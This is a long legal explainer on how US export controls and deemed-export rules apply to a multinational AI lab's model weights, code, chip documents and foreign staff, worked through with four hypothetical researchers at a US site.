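# Export controls and deemed-export rules for a multinational AI lab in the US, UK, EU and Singapore

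## What export controls cover and the example lab

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or sharing them with certain foreigners. Some of these laws cover weapons, but an AI lab mostly deals with those that cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the main dual-use rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore have their own rules.

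Export controls affect a lab with international staff in several ways. The lab buys powerful chips, which the US government restricts. It may hold model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the code that runs them, make up an AI model. Its researchers come from many countries, so a controlled document can reach a foreign national without leaving the building.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, sets out the purposes of the US controls. They are meant to keep items from being used in weapons proliferation, terrorism or military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies. They also serve foreign policy, including human rights, and international commitments. Under the Act, the government should use controls only after weighing the effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. Congress also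 recognized that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can get the item elsewhere, and it told the President to seek matching controls from other governments.

The case for controlling AI hardware is similar. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, cites the concern that large amounts of computing power let a rival train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence".) BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule aims to bring the controls on remote use of advanced chips closer to those on shipping them.

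### Why knowledge counts

A ban on selling a machine achieves little if the buyer can learn how to build one. Congress therefore defined an "item" in the U.S. Code as a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" as including information, in tangible or intangible form, that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. For example, a chip is a commodity, and the design documents a factory uses to make it are technology.

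Under the U.S. Code, the controls apply whether the transfer is a sale, a voluntary handover, a joint venture or an arrangement between two branches of one company. A lab that emails a controlled design file from its US office to its London office has exported it, even though nobody paid and the file stayed inside the organization.

The knowledge doesn't have to cross a border, either. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. An explanation at a whiteboard can be enough. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers organizations not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States. A release to a foreign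 person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A release in another country to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport.

With some exceptions, the EAR does not cover published information, the results of fundamental research or the contents of university courses.

### What a license is

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, a license covers only the items, uses and parties that the applicant described, and often carries conditions. BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application makes it void from the day of issue. A license to release technology to an organization also covers the permanent and regular foreign employees of the facilities named on it, unless a condition excludes certain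 nationalities or the employee is personally barred.

Within nine days of receiving a license application, BIS must take a first step, such as approving it, giving notice that it intends to refuse it, or referring it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review the application, and a department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend an answer. If the departments disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and as far as the President. The whole process has a 90-day limit, which excludes time spent on steps such as certain checks on the recipient and consultations with other governments. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that licensing slowed on average over the period it reviews. A lab that needs someone to start work on a fixed date probably shouldn't count on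 a decision within 90 days.

Many transactions need no license. Even when the EAR applies to an item, the lab may be able to send it to most countries without a license. Where a license is required, a license exception may apply. This is a standing permission in the regulations that a lab can use without filing an application if it meets the conditions.

### Five questions

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project. For an AI lab, it helps to rearrange these into five questions by splitting the recipient into the individual and the organization behind them, and combining the last two facts.

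The exporter first identifies the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control. An item that falls under the EAR but is not on the list is classified as EAR99, which usually means fewer restrictions. Mistakes at this step can be expensive. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff used a test from import law that is not in the EAR and decided that the products now counted as foreign-made. According to Miller & Chevalier, the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, the most the statute allowed.

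The exporter next checks the destination. For most countries, the exporter looks up the reasons for control listed in the item's entry in a table called the Country Chart. An X for the country means the export needs a license unless an exception applies. A few embargoed countries, including Iran, have separate rules.

Sharing controlled knowledge with a person can count as an export to a foreign country, so the person's nationality matters. Under the EAR, that country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe this as the general policy for people with ties to more than one foreign country. By contrast, the separate US rules on arms exports, as FindLaw's *§ 22.120.17 Export* reproduces them, treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency.

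The fourth question is about the organization. Some rules depend on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the office in question is. For advanced chips, BIS applies such a headquarters test to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A separate test is whether the organization is on the Entity List, the US list of organizations to which exports need a license. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures after selling to a customer that, BIS alleged, it had reason to know was an alias of a listed Chinese military university. A rule that would extend the listing to companies at least half owned by listed ones is on hold until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls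 for Affiliates* (2026).

The last factor is how the item will be used. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China. This requirement does not apply if those companies use the power for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shopper, even if the chips, data center and customers are the same.

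### Two people in London

The third and fourth questions can have opposite answers, but they are easy to confuse because people tend to speak loosely of "Chinese access" to a technology.

Suppose a Chinese citizen works in London for a British institute, and a colleague shows her a chip maker's design document that falls under the EAR. That is a deemed reexport to China, and it needs a license if sending the document to China would need one. The institute may be able to rely on special provisions for employees, and BIS notes in one of them that nationality does not in itself prohibit access. When the institute orders advanced chips, her nationality does not affect the headquarters test, because the institute and any parent are headquartered in Britain.

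Now suppose a British citizen works in the London office of a Chinese company. Showing him the document is not a deemed reexport, because he is a citizen of the country where it happens. The document also reaches his employer, and that transfer needs a separate check. But if the office orders advanced chips, the seller needs a license, even though the chips would stay in London and a British citizen would run them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the new data-center control also depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

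So a lab that checks only passports will miss the second case, and one that checks only organizations will miss the first.

### The example lab

To compare the four jurisdictions, we use the same hypothetical lab and change only its site. The lab is an international institute with 300 staff and 2,000 H100-class chips, meaning chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor for training and running large AI models. Its headquarters is outside the United States, Macau and the D:5 countries. Being headquartered outside the United States makes the example harder, because the November 2026 rule exempts some companies with a US headquarters from a requirement that others face.

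Four members of staff serve as test cases:

- a German citizen, whose country is a close US ally;
- a Chinese citizen, whose country is in Group D:5;
- a researcher born in Iran whose latest citizenship is Canadian, for whom it matters whether a rule looks at present or past nationality;
- an Indian citizen with US permanent residence, whose passport and immigration status point to different countries.

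Each of them wants to do four things. They differ in what actually reaches the researcher:

- Querying a US company's closed model through an interface. The researcher sends in text and gets text back, and the weights stay on the company's machines.
- Studying the raw weights of that same model, for instance to work out how it arrives at its answers. Here the researcher can inspect the numbers themselves.
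- Studying openly published weights, which anyone can download.
- Low-level work on the chips that needs the chip maker's controlled design information, such as tracing a fault to a part of the circuit that the public manuals leave out.

That makes sixteen pairs of person and task at each site. Hardware is a separate problem because a researcher may be allowed to do the work at a site where the lab cannot legally send the chips.

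The lab first determines which of its weights, code and research fall under the EAR, and under which entries. BIS also starts with scope, because someone whose item and activity are both outside the EAR can skip the remaining steps. Next, the lab checks how the deemed-export rule applies to the four people at a site in the United States, where the rule takes its simplest form. It must then account for government orders aimed at specific models, such as the June 2026 order against two models of the US company Anthropic, because such orders can add limits that the general rules lack.

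Next, the lab checks how far the US rules apply abroad, since many of them still cover an item after it leaves the United States. They can also cover goods made entirely outside the country. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software from its German subsidiaries, which had used US-derived equipment to make products for Huawei, the Chinese technology group. The lab then works out whether its 2,000 chips can get to each site.

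The lab then applies the law of the host country, where the site is located (the United Kingdom, an EU member state or Singapore). It must follow both sets of rules, because BIS makes clear that complying with US law does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, and that complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from US law. The remaining steps are to turn the answers into working arrangements, with access rights, licenses and exceptions for particular people, and to compare the sites.

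## Classifying model weights, code and research under US law

The institute first needs to find out how US law classifies what it holds. Under BIS's scope rules, the EAR applies to everything in the United States and to everything of US origin wherever it is, apart from listed exclusions.

### Technology, source code and object code

The EAR defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces this definition. The information can take almost any form, including a drawing, a formula, a table or a conversation. Information outside the definition, such as payroll records, is not subject to the EAR.

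Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read, and object code is the version that a compiler makes from it for a computer to execute. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but not object code. If a foreign researcher in California reads the source code of a controlled chip-design program, that is a deemed export, but only running the compiled program is not. Emailing the compiled program to London would still be an export.

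The list's codes, or ECCNs, follow the same division. The letter is D for software, E for technology, and A, B or C for physical goods. For example, advanced AI chips are in 3A090, and the technology for making them is in 3E001.

Much of an AI lab's own code, such as training scripts and evaluation tools, probably has no entry of its own and counts as EAR99. Encryption code is one exception, and another affects labs that test whether models can hack. ECCN 4E001, as printed in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly software that gets past a computer's defenses. The entry excludes vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, so a lab that reports the flaws it finds has some protection, but one that builds a library of working attacks should check whether the entry covers its work.

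### Published information

The EAR does not cover published technology or software, meaning roughly that the public can get it and is free to pass it on. A paper on a public website qualifies, and so do weights that anyone may download and share. A draft can qualify before publication if the author sends it to co-authors, reviewers or conference organizers and intends it to become public.

Some developers call a model open but give the weights only to applicants they approve, or forbid recipients to redistribute them. Such weights may not count as published. The institute should check the terms for these restrictions and keep a copy of the terms as they stood on the day of the download.

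Some published files remain subject to the EAR. Encryption source code in a printed book is outside the EAR, but BIS still regulates the same code on a disk, and encryption software that is already public must meet further conditions before it leaves the EAR. Under the 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver also stay under the EAR, even after someone posts them online. BIS has therefore already narrowed the exclusion for published material twice for files that machines can run.

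### Fundamental research

A second exclusion covers research that is not yet public. BIS's rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes such material from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. It can take place outside a university. According to BIS's answers to common questions, research keeps this status even if the paper is rejected, because the test is whether the researchers intended to publish.

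The institute loses this exclusion for research results if its contract lets a sponsor veto a paper, because the results are then no longer free for publication and the EAR applies to them. A sponsor may still review a draft to remove confidential information that it supplied, or to protect a patent if the delay is temporary. A result also becomes subject to the EAR once the institute decides to keep it secret.

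In its guidance, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, treats a project as outside the exclusion if the researchers have accepted citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. This is more cautious than the EAR's wording, which concentrates on publication. On this reading, an institute that tries to be careful by promising a partner that no Chinese citizen will work on a project may turn research it could share freely into research it has to check person by person.

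The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. Controlled technology that a partner releases to the institute for use in the research remains controlled.

Suppose a US company lets the institute study the raw weights of its closed model and gives it confidential notes on the chips that run it. The institute plans to publish its findings, and no one can stop it from doing so. The findings are then outside the EAR from the start, and the German and Chinese researchers can discuss them freely. This exclusion doesn't cover the weights or the chip notes. The institute should keep its findings and the company's material in separate folders with separate access lists, because a draft that quotes the chip notes contains controlled technology.

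### The one list entry for weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had one entry written for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The 2025 rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule added this entry and also set worldwide controls on advanced chips.

BIS gave several reasons for controlling weights. Someone who holds a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of all the model's capabilities. The other parts of a model, such as its general design, are often public or easy to reconstruct, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips.

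The entry covered the "parameters", meaning any values learned in training, of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations (single pieces of arithmetic). BIS gave a worked example for a simple neural network layer with N parameters. Running one piece of training data forward through the layer takes 2N operations, and working backward to correct the parameters takes 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), would need 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

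Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning data did not. BIS also tried to stop developers from getting around the threshold by using a large model to generate training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well.

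The control exempted published weights. It also exempted models made by training published weights further, unless that further training used at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Closed models were exempt if they needed less training than it would take to match the best published model, so the control would have covered fewer of them as open models improved. BIS saw little point in controlling a model's weights when anyone could download an equally good model.

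Weights that remained within the entry needed a license for every destination. BIS would treat an application according to where the organization was headquartered. It favored the United States and eighteen other places, including the United Kingdom and ten EU members, among them Germany, France and Ireland, but not Singapore. Organizations with their headquarters and any ultimate parent in a favored place could often use a license exception, but they had to meet certain security standards if they kept the weights in a country that was not on the list. For organizations headquartered anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

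The entry also covered weights that no American had worked on. If a French company trained a large closed model in Paris on chips subject to the EAR, the weights became subject to the EAR too, and stayed so even after further training on other chips. BIS argued that a model made with US technology is as dangerous as one made in the United States, and that training at this scale was impossible without such chips.

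For staff, the most important part was an exemption from the deemed-export rules. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, limits the exemption to "permanent regular employees" of organizations headquartered in the United States or a favored place. BIS's explanation of the rule described them more loosely as persons employed by those organizations. If our institute were headquartered in London, the Chinese citizen on its permanent staff could have studied the weights at a US site without a deemed-export license. If it were headquartered in Singapore, even the German citizen would have needed one. A visiting student might have needed one in either case.

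The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an interface. BIS wanted people around the world to use the best US models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### Eighteen months on paper

Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

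Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule. The department replied that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the instruction not to enforce was final, applied to everyone and required no further step, so it counted as a rule. GAO also noted that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

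On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of the rule that set new limits on advanced chips, and noted that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". In theory, a company that sent covered weights abroad between May 2025 and that date broke a rule that was in force. A prosecution seems very unlikely, because BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce the rule. Still, an institute that received closed weights in those months would do well to keep that announcement with its records.

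### What weights are now

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry written for weights. That does not put them outside the EAR. If they are technology or software of US origin, they are subject to it as EAR99 unless an exclusion or another entry applies. No rule now in force settles which of the two they are, or whether they are either. The answer changes what counts as an export:

| If weights are | Showing them to a foreign colleague in the US | Sending the file abroad |
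|---|---|---|
| Technology | Deemed export | Export |
| Source code | Deemed export | Export |
| Object code | Not an export | Export |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

The best evidence that model weights are technology is how BIS wrote 4E091. BIS used the letter E, which marks technology entries, and called the weights technology in several places. It also exempted certain employees from the deemed-export rules, which would have been pointless if weights were object code. The definition of technology can also be made to fit, because nobody can operate a trained model without its weights, and technology can take the form of a table of numbers. But technology is supposed to be information for developing, producing or using an item, and it is odd to describe weights as information about how to use a model when they are most of the model.

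The argument for classifying weights as software starts from the same rule, in which BIS explained that AI models are "software programs". A computer runs the weights, and people usually receive them as a file along with the code. But a program is a sequence of instructions, and weights are numbers that the instructions act on. If weights are software anyway, they seem closer to object code than to source code, since no one writes them and almost no one can read them. That comparison is less clear than it was, because some of the institute's researchers study weights in order to read them.

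Weights may also be neither software nor technology, in which case they would be outside the EAR and BIS would have to change its definitions before it could control them. This is the weakest reading for a lab to rely on. Congress defined controllable items broadly, BIS has already claimed the power to control weights once, and nothing in its reasons for dropping that rule suggests it has changed its mind about that power. A lab cannot easily settle the question by requesting a classification, because under BIS's rules no one may treat the reply as a decision that the item is subject to the EAR.

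Whether weights count as technology or object code makes little difference to most foreign researchers today. EAR99 technology usually needs no license, even for a Chinese citizen, as long as no embargo, listed organization or prohibited use is involved. The classification would matter more if BIS imposed a new control. It can do so with a letter to one company, as with Anthropic's two models in June 2026, or by placing an unlisted item in a temporary series of entries while it decides how to classify it. If weights are technology, a new control could bar a Chinese researcher in the US office from a file her colleagues are using. She could keep working with it there if weights are object code, unless the control itself defined access more broadly.

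A careful lab should therefore treat closed weights as EAR99 technology and record who has access to them. It should review specialized models more closely. If someone trains a model on a chip maker's secret designs and a user could recover those designs from the weights, sharing the weights may amount to sharing the designs, which are on the Commerce Control List.

### Should the law control open weights?

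The reasons for controlling closed weights seem to apply even more strongly to open ones, because anyone can copy open weights, remove the safeguards and keep the copy permanently. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The last chance to control the weights themselves is before publication.

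In 2025 BIS decided against controlling open model weights. It pointed out that open weights let small groups study the safety of models and defend against attacks, and let small companies build products such as translation tools for which the leading labs lack the expertise. Governments can also examine an open model without asking its developer. But the decision was based partly on the facts at the time. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It said the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep watching.

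If open models become dangerous enough, BIS's own reasoning would support controlling them, and the rules on encryption and gun files show how it might write such a control. But the control would do little about models from other countries. A US developer would have to hold back its weights while users downloaded a foreign model of similar ability. Congress had this situation in mind when it warned that controls by one country alone tend to be less effective.

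A license requirement for publishing would also raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects speech. US courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission before someone speaks. In the closest precedent, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website challenged the EAR. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

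Supporters of open weights can argue that researchers publish weights, like source code, so that others can examine them, test a paper's claims and build on the work. The obvious reply is that people exchange ideas by reading source code, whereas hardly anyone reads weights and people download them for what they do. *Junger* helps both sides because the court held that code does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it also makes a machine do something, but accepted that national security can outweigh that protection and that what the code can do matters in weighing the two.

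Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. That seems sensible, since courts in other areas have required short deadlines and quick access to a judge when officials license speech. The export licensing process, with its 90-day limit and many pauses, was not designed to meet those requirements.

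The speech argument is of limited use to our institute. It is strongest for someone in the United States who wants to publish, and much weaker for a company that wants to show a secret file to one employee. The Supreme Court also held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so an institute in London or Singapore could not bring the claim itself.

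### The materials behind the four tasks

When a researcher queries a closed model, the institute has only text to classify, which it can treat like any other information. A summary of published papers is outside the EAR. If a colleague has pasted a confidential chip design into the conversation, the design is still controlled technology, and so is any answer that repeats it. The general rules do not treat an ordinary answer as a transfer of the weights, though a government order aimed at a particular model can restrict access to that model.

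The raw weights of the same model are unpublished, and the research exclusion does not cover them because they are an input to the research. Now that 4E091 is gone, they are most likely EAR99 technology, subject to the doubts above. The institute's findings about how the model works are outside the EAR if it intends to publish them and is still free to do so.

Openly published weights are outside the EAR for all four researchers, provided the terms allow people to share them. If the institute trains the weights further and keeps the new version private, that version does not count as published, and the institute should classify it like any other private weights. The original weights remain outside the EAR.

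Of the four materials, only the chip maker's design information is clearly controlled. H100-class chips fall under 3A090, and the information needed to develop or produce them is technology under 3E001. But public manuals are published information, and the 4E001 entry for computer technology does not cover information for the "use" of computers built around these chips. An engineer who needs to know how to install a server therefore faces different controls from one who needs the circuit layout to trace a fault. The institute should ask the chip maker for each document's ECCN before anyone opens it, and for a version without the design details if that would be enough for the job.

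## Deciding which staff need a license at a US site

Suppose the institute's site is in California. The institute knows how US law classifies its weights, code and chip documents, and must now decide which of the four researchers may see them without a license. It starts with BIS's deemed-export rule in section 734.13 of the EAR.

The institute therefore needs a deemed-export license only if four conditions are met: someone releases technology or source code, it is subject to the EAR, the recipient is a foreign person, and the rules require a license for that person's country. Checking the recipient first often saves time, because the rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

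### What counts as a release

Under the current section 734.15, a foreign national's visual inspection of equipment or facilities is a release only if it reveals technology or source code. Walking past a rack of servers reveals nothing about the circuits inside. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) was broader. Visual inspection of US-origin equipment and facilities was enough, so a walk through a server room might have counted.

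A visit can still lead to a release. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary for the university's researchers, lists site visits, demonstrations and oral briefings among the ways a release can happen. If an engineer opens a server during a tour and explains an unpublished part of the chip's layout, the visitors have received technology. Sharing the same details on a screen, in a code review or in a group chat would also be a release.

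If a researcher could open a file in a shared folder but never does, the file has probably not been released to them, because a release depends on what a person inspects or receives. Without access logs, though, the institute would struggle to show that nobody opened it. Handing over a password or decryption key needs the same permission as the release itself if the person handing it over knows that a release will follow.

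Running a chip is ordinarily not a release, because sending a job to the cluster and getting results back doesn't reveal how to design or make the chip. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, which includes compiled software. So the Chinese citizen can train a model on H100-class chips in California, using the chip maker's compiled drivers, without a deemed-export license. If the job requires the drivers' source code or a confidential manual, the institute has to classify that material first.

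Querying a closed model is similar. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes BIS's long-standing position that there was no export when people abroad remotely used software a company hosted on a US server, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology. A user in California is an easier case. The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed this position for data centers that supply companies headquartered in China, but one employee's nationality does not make that rule apply.

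The institute should also check files that arrive from its offices abroad. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) confirm that sending something into the United States is not an export. But once a file is in the United States, it is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for published research. If the London office emails a confidential chip design to California, the email needs no US license, but showing the design to a foreign colleague in California might need one.

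### Who is a foreign person

The Indian citizen is a US permanent resident. BIS treats permanent residents the same as naturalized citizens for this purpose, so her Indian citizenship doesn't affect whether she needs a license.

Whether an employee counts as a foreign person depends on their current status. Someone whose application for permanent residence is pending is still a foreign person, even after ten years in the country on work visas. If the lab restricts someone's access while an application is pending, it should review the restriction when the person's status changes.

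Organizations can be foreign persons too. The institute is headquartered abroad, so it should incorporate its US office or at least organize it to do business in the United States. Otherwise, a chip maker that gives the office a controlled document may be making a deemed export even before any researcher opens it.

Someone can be a foreign person under one part of the EAR and a "U.S. person" under another. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explain that, for certain limits on helping Chinese chip plants, anyone physically in the United States is a U.S. person. The Chinese citizen in California is therefore a foreign person when a colleague shows her a design file, but a U.S. person if she services equipment at an advanced chip plant in China or arranges for someone to ship equipment there. She may need a license for either activity even if the equipment itself is outside the EAR.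 An exclusion in place since 2023 for individuals who work for organizations headquartered in some allied countries might cover her, depending on where the institute is based.

### Which country counts

The rule assigns each person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The German and Chinese citizens have no other status, so they are assigned to Germany and China. The researcher born in Iran is assigned to Canada.

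For licensing, a person counts under the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, regardless of which passport they carry. A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts under Canada, even if she still travels on a Chinese passport. A German citizen who later became a permanent resident of China counts under China. A temporary work permit or student visa does not change the country. The institute therefore needs to ask when each person obtained each status, in a way that complies with discrimination law.

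The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* page still reproduces an older version of the rule, under which a release was an export to the person's "home country or countries". According to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, the current wording dates from June 2016. An administrator working from the older text might restrict the Canadian researcher because of her birthplace, although the EAR does not require this.

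Past citizenships also count under the arms-export rules, so the result for her would be different if she was once an Iranian citizen. An AI lab will rarely hold anything covered by those rules, but one that works with a defense contractor might, and it should not reuse its EAR answers for those items.

There is a reasonable case for either approach. Looking at every past citizenship catches people who have changed passports but kept their ties to a government of concern. It also catches a probably much larger group who left because they wanted nothing to do with that government. Going by the latest status is easy and gives an employer a definite answer, but a person can change that answer by moving.

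### From the country to the license

Once the institute knows the country, it looks up the reasons for control in the document's list entry. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of section 742.6 as of 8 June 2026, shows that items in RS Column 1 need a license for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. For a document in that column, the Iran-born Canadian would not need a license, but the German researcher would unless an exception applied, even though Germany is a close ally.

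One document can also fall under several kinds of control at once. BIS notes that many items on the list do, and mentions national security, missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation and regional stability. The institute has to check each control, because an exemption from one leaves the others in place.

### The exemption for advanced-chip technology

Under the text in force in June 2026, showing the design of an H100-class chip to a Chinese citizen in California did not require a license, although sending the chip itself to China requires one. Section 742.6(a)(6) contains the regional-stability controls on advanced chips and the related software and technology. Under subparagraph (iv), those license requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports".

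The exemption covers technology for the chips, for the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, and for certain chip-making machines. It applies regardless of an employee's nationality or how long they have worked at the lab.

BIS created these controls in October 2022. It stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. In January 2023, BIS confirmed the exemption in its answers to common questions. BIS revised the controls in October 2023 and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, invited comments on deemed exports. The exemption was still in place more than two years later.

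It is unclear whether the deemed-export exemption survived the rule of 19 November 2026, which changed the paragraph containing it. BIS put its new license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil into subparagraph (iii), which is within the range that the exemption covered in June. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a change to deemed exports. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists two deletions from section 742.6: the worldwide license requirement for chips and the requirement for model weights.

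The exemption therefore probably still stands. Removing it would have affected Chinese engineers throughout the US chip industry, and BIS would hardly have left that out of its summary. But this is inferred only from the summary not mentioning a removal. Before anyone gives a Chinese colleague access to the design files, the institute's lawyers should read the version of subparagraph (iv) in force that day.

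Our German and Canadian researchers would need no license under these controls even without the exemption. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the earlier country-based requirements, which apply to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added the five new countries. These requirements don't cover Germany or Canada. The Chinese citizen would need a license without the exemption, and so would a colleague from Singapore or Brazil.

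It also applies only inside the United States. If the Chinese researcher opens the design file while visiting her family in Shanghai, the file has left the United States, and that is an ordinary export. The same applies to the German researcher on a trip to Singapore. The November rule has an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, but our institute is not, so he would need a license or an exception to take a document he reads freely in California.

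The exemption for deemed exports also doesn't cover controls that depend on use. In its 2023 answers on chip-making equipment, BIS stated that even EAR99 technology needs a license if it is destined for developing or producing chips at a plant in China that makes advanced chips. If a researcher in California plans to pass on a document for that purpose, the institute can't rely on the exemption.

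A visitor still on a Chinese company's payroll is a harder case because the exemption concerns the visitor's nationality, while the headquarters test, which BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities* (2026) restates, applies to the employer. If the visitor reports back to the company, the institute has to check separately whether that transfer needs a license.

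### Is the exemption a loophole?

Critics can fairly say that the exemption undermines the controls, because an engineer can remember a design she has studied and border officers cannot inspect her memory. BIS acknowledged in its 2023 answers that people who have received technology retain the knowledge.

On the other side, taking controlled technology to China still requires a license, so the exemption doesn't make it legal to pass on what she learned. US chip companies also recruit from around the world, and if each Chinese engineer needed a license for each new kind of design information, some would go to work for a competitor abroad, possibly in China. How strong this argument is depends on how many would leave and how much those who stay would pass on, both of which are hard to measure.

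BIS itself has not settled on one answer. For some newer technologies it has chosen to restrict Chinese nationals inside the United States.

### Nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria

The deemed-export exemption applies only to regional-stability controls. In January 2023 BIS pointed out that advanced chips and the related software and technology are also controlled for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls have no deemed-export exemption, so BIS concluded that people from Iran, North Korea and Syria need a license.

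The rule on most recent citizenship therefore decides the outcome for one of the four. The researcher born in Iran is treated as Canadian, so the anti-terrorism controls do not affect her. If she had a brother at the institute who had moved to Canada on a work permit but was still only an Iranian citizen, he would need a license to read the same chip document. His Chinese colleague would not need one as long as the exemption stands.

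It is less certain that Syrian employees still need a license, because US policy toward Syria has eased since 2023. In August 2026 a rule on license applications for high-performance computers, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still named Syria alongside Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but this is only indirect evidence about deemed exports of chip technology. An institute with a Syrian employee should assume the license requirement still applies until it has checked the current country rules.

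In 2023, BIS took the position that someone who lawfully received technology before a new control took effect needs no new license for it. They do need a license for different technology, even under the same ECCN. If BIS ended the exemption tomorrow and took the same view, the Chinese researcher could keep using the documents she had already studied but would need a license to receive new ones.

### Technology that does restrict Chinese nationals

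In September 2024 BIS added controls on several advanced technologies, in paragraph (a)(10) of section 742.6, that treat deemed exports differently. They have an exclusion for most foreign employees, but it generally does not cover people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5, both of which include China.

The technologies include:

- methods for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer structure in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel it flows through;
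- quantum computers and some of their components and materials;
- masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which carry the pattern that a machine prints onto a chip.

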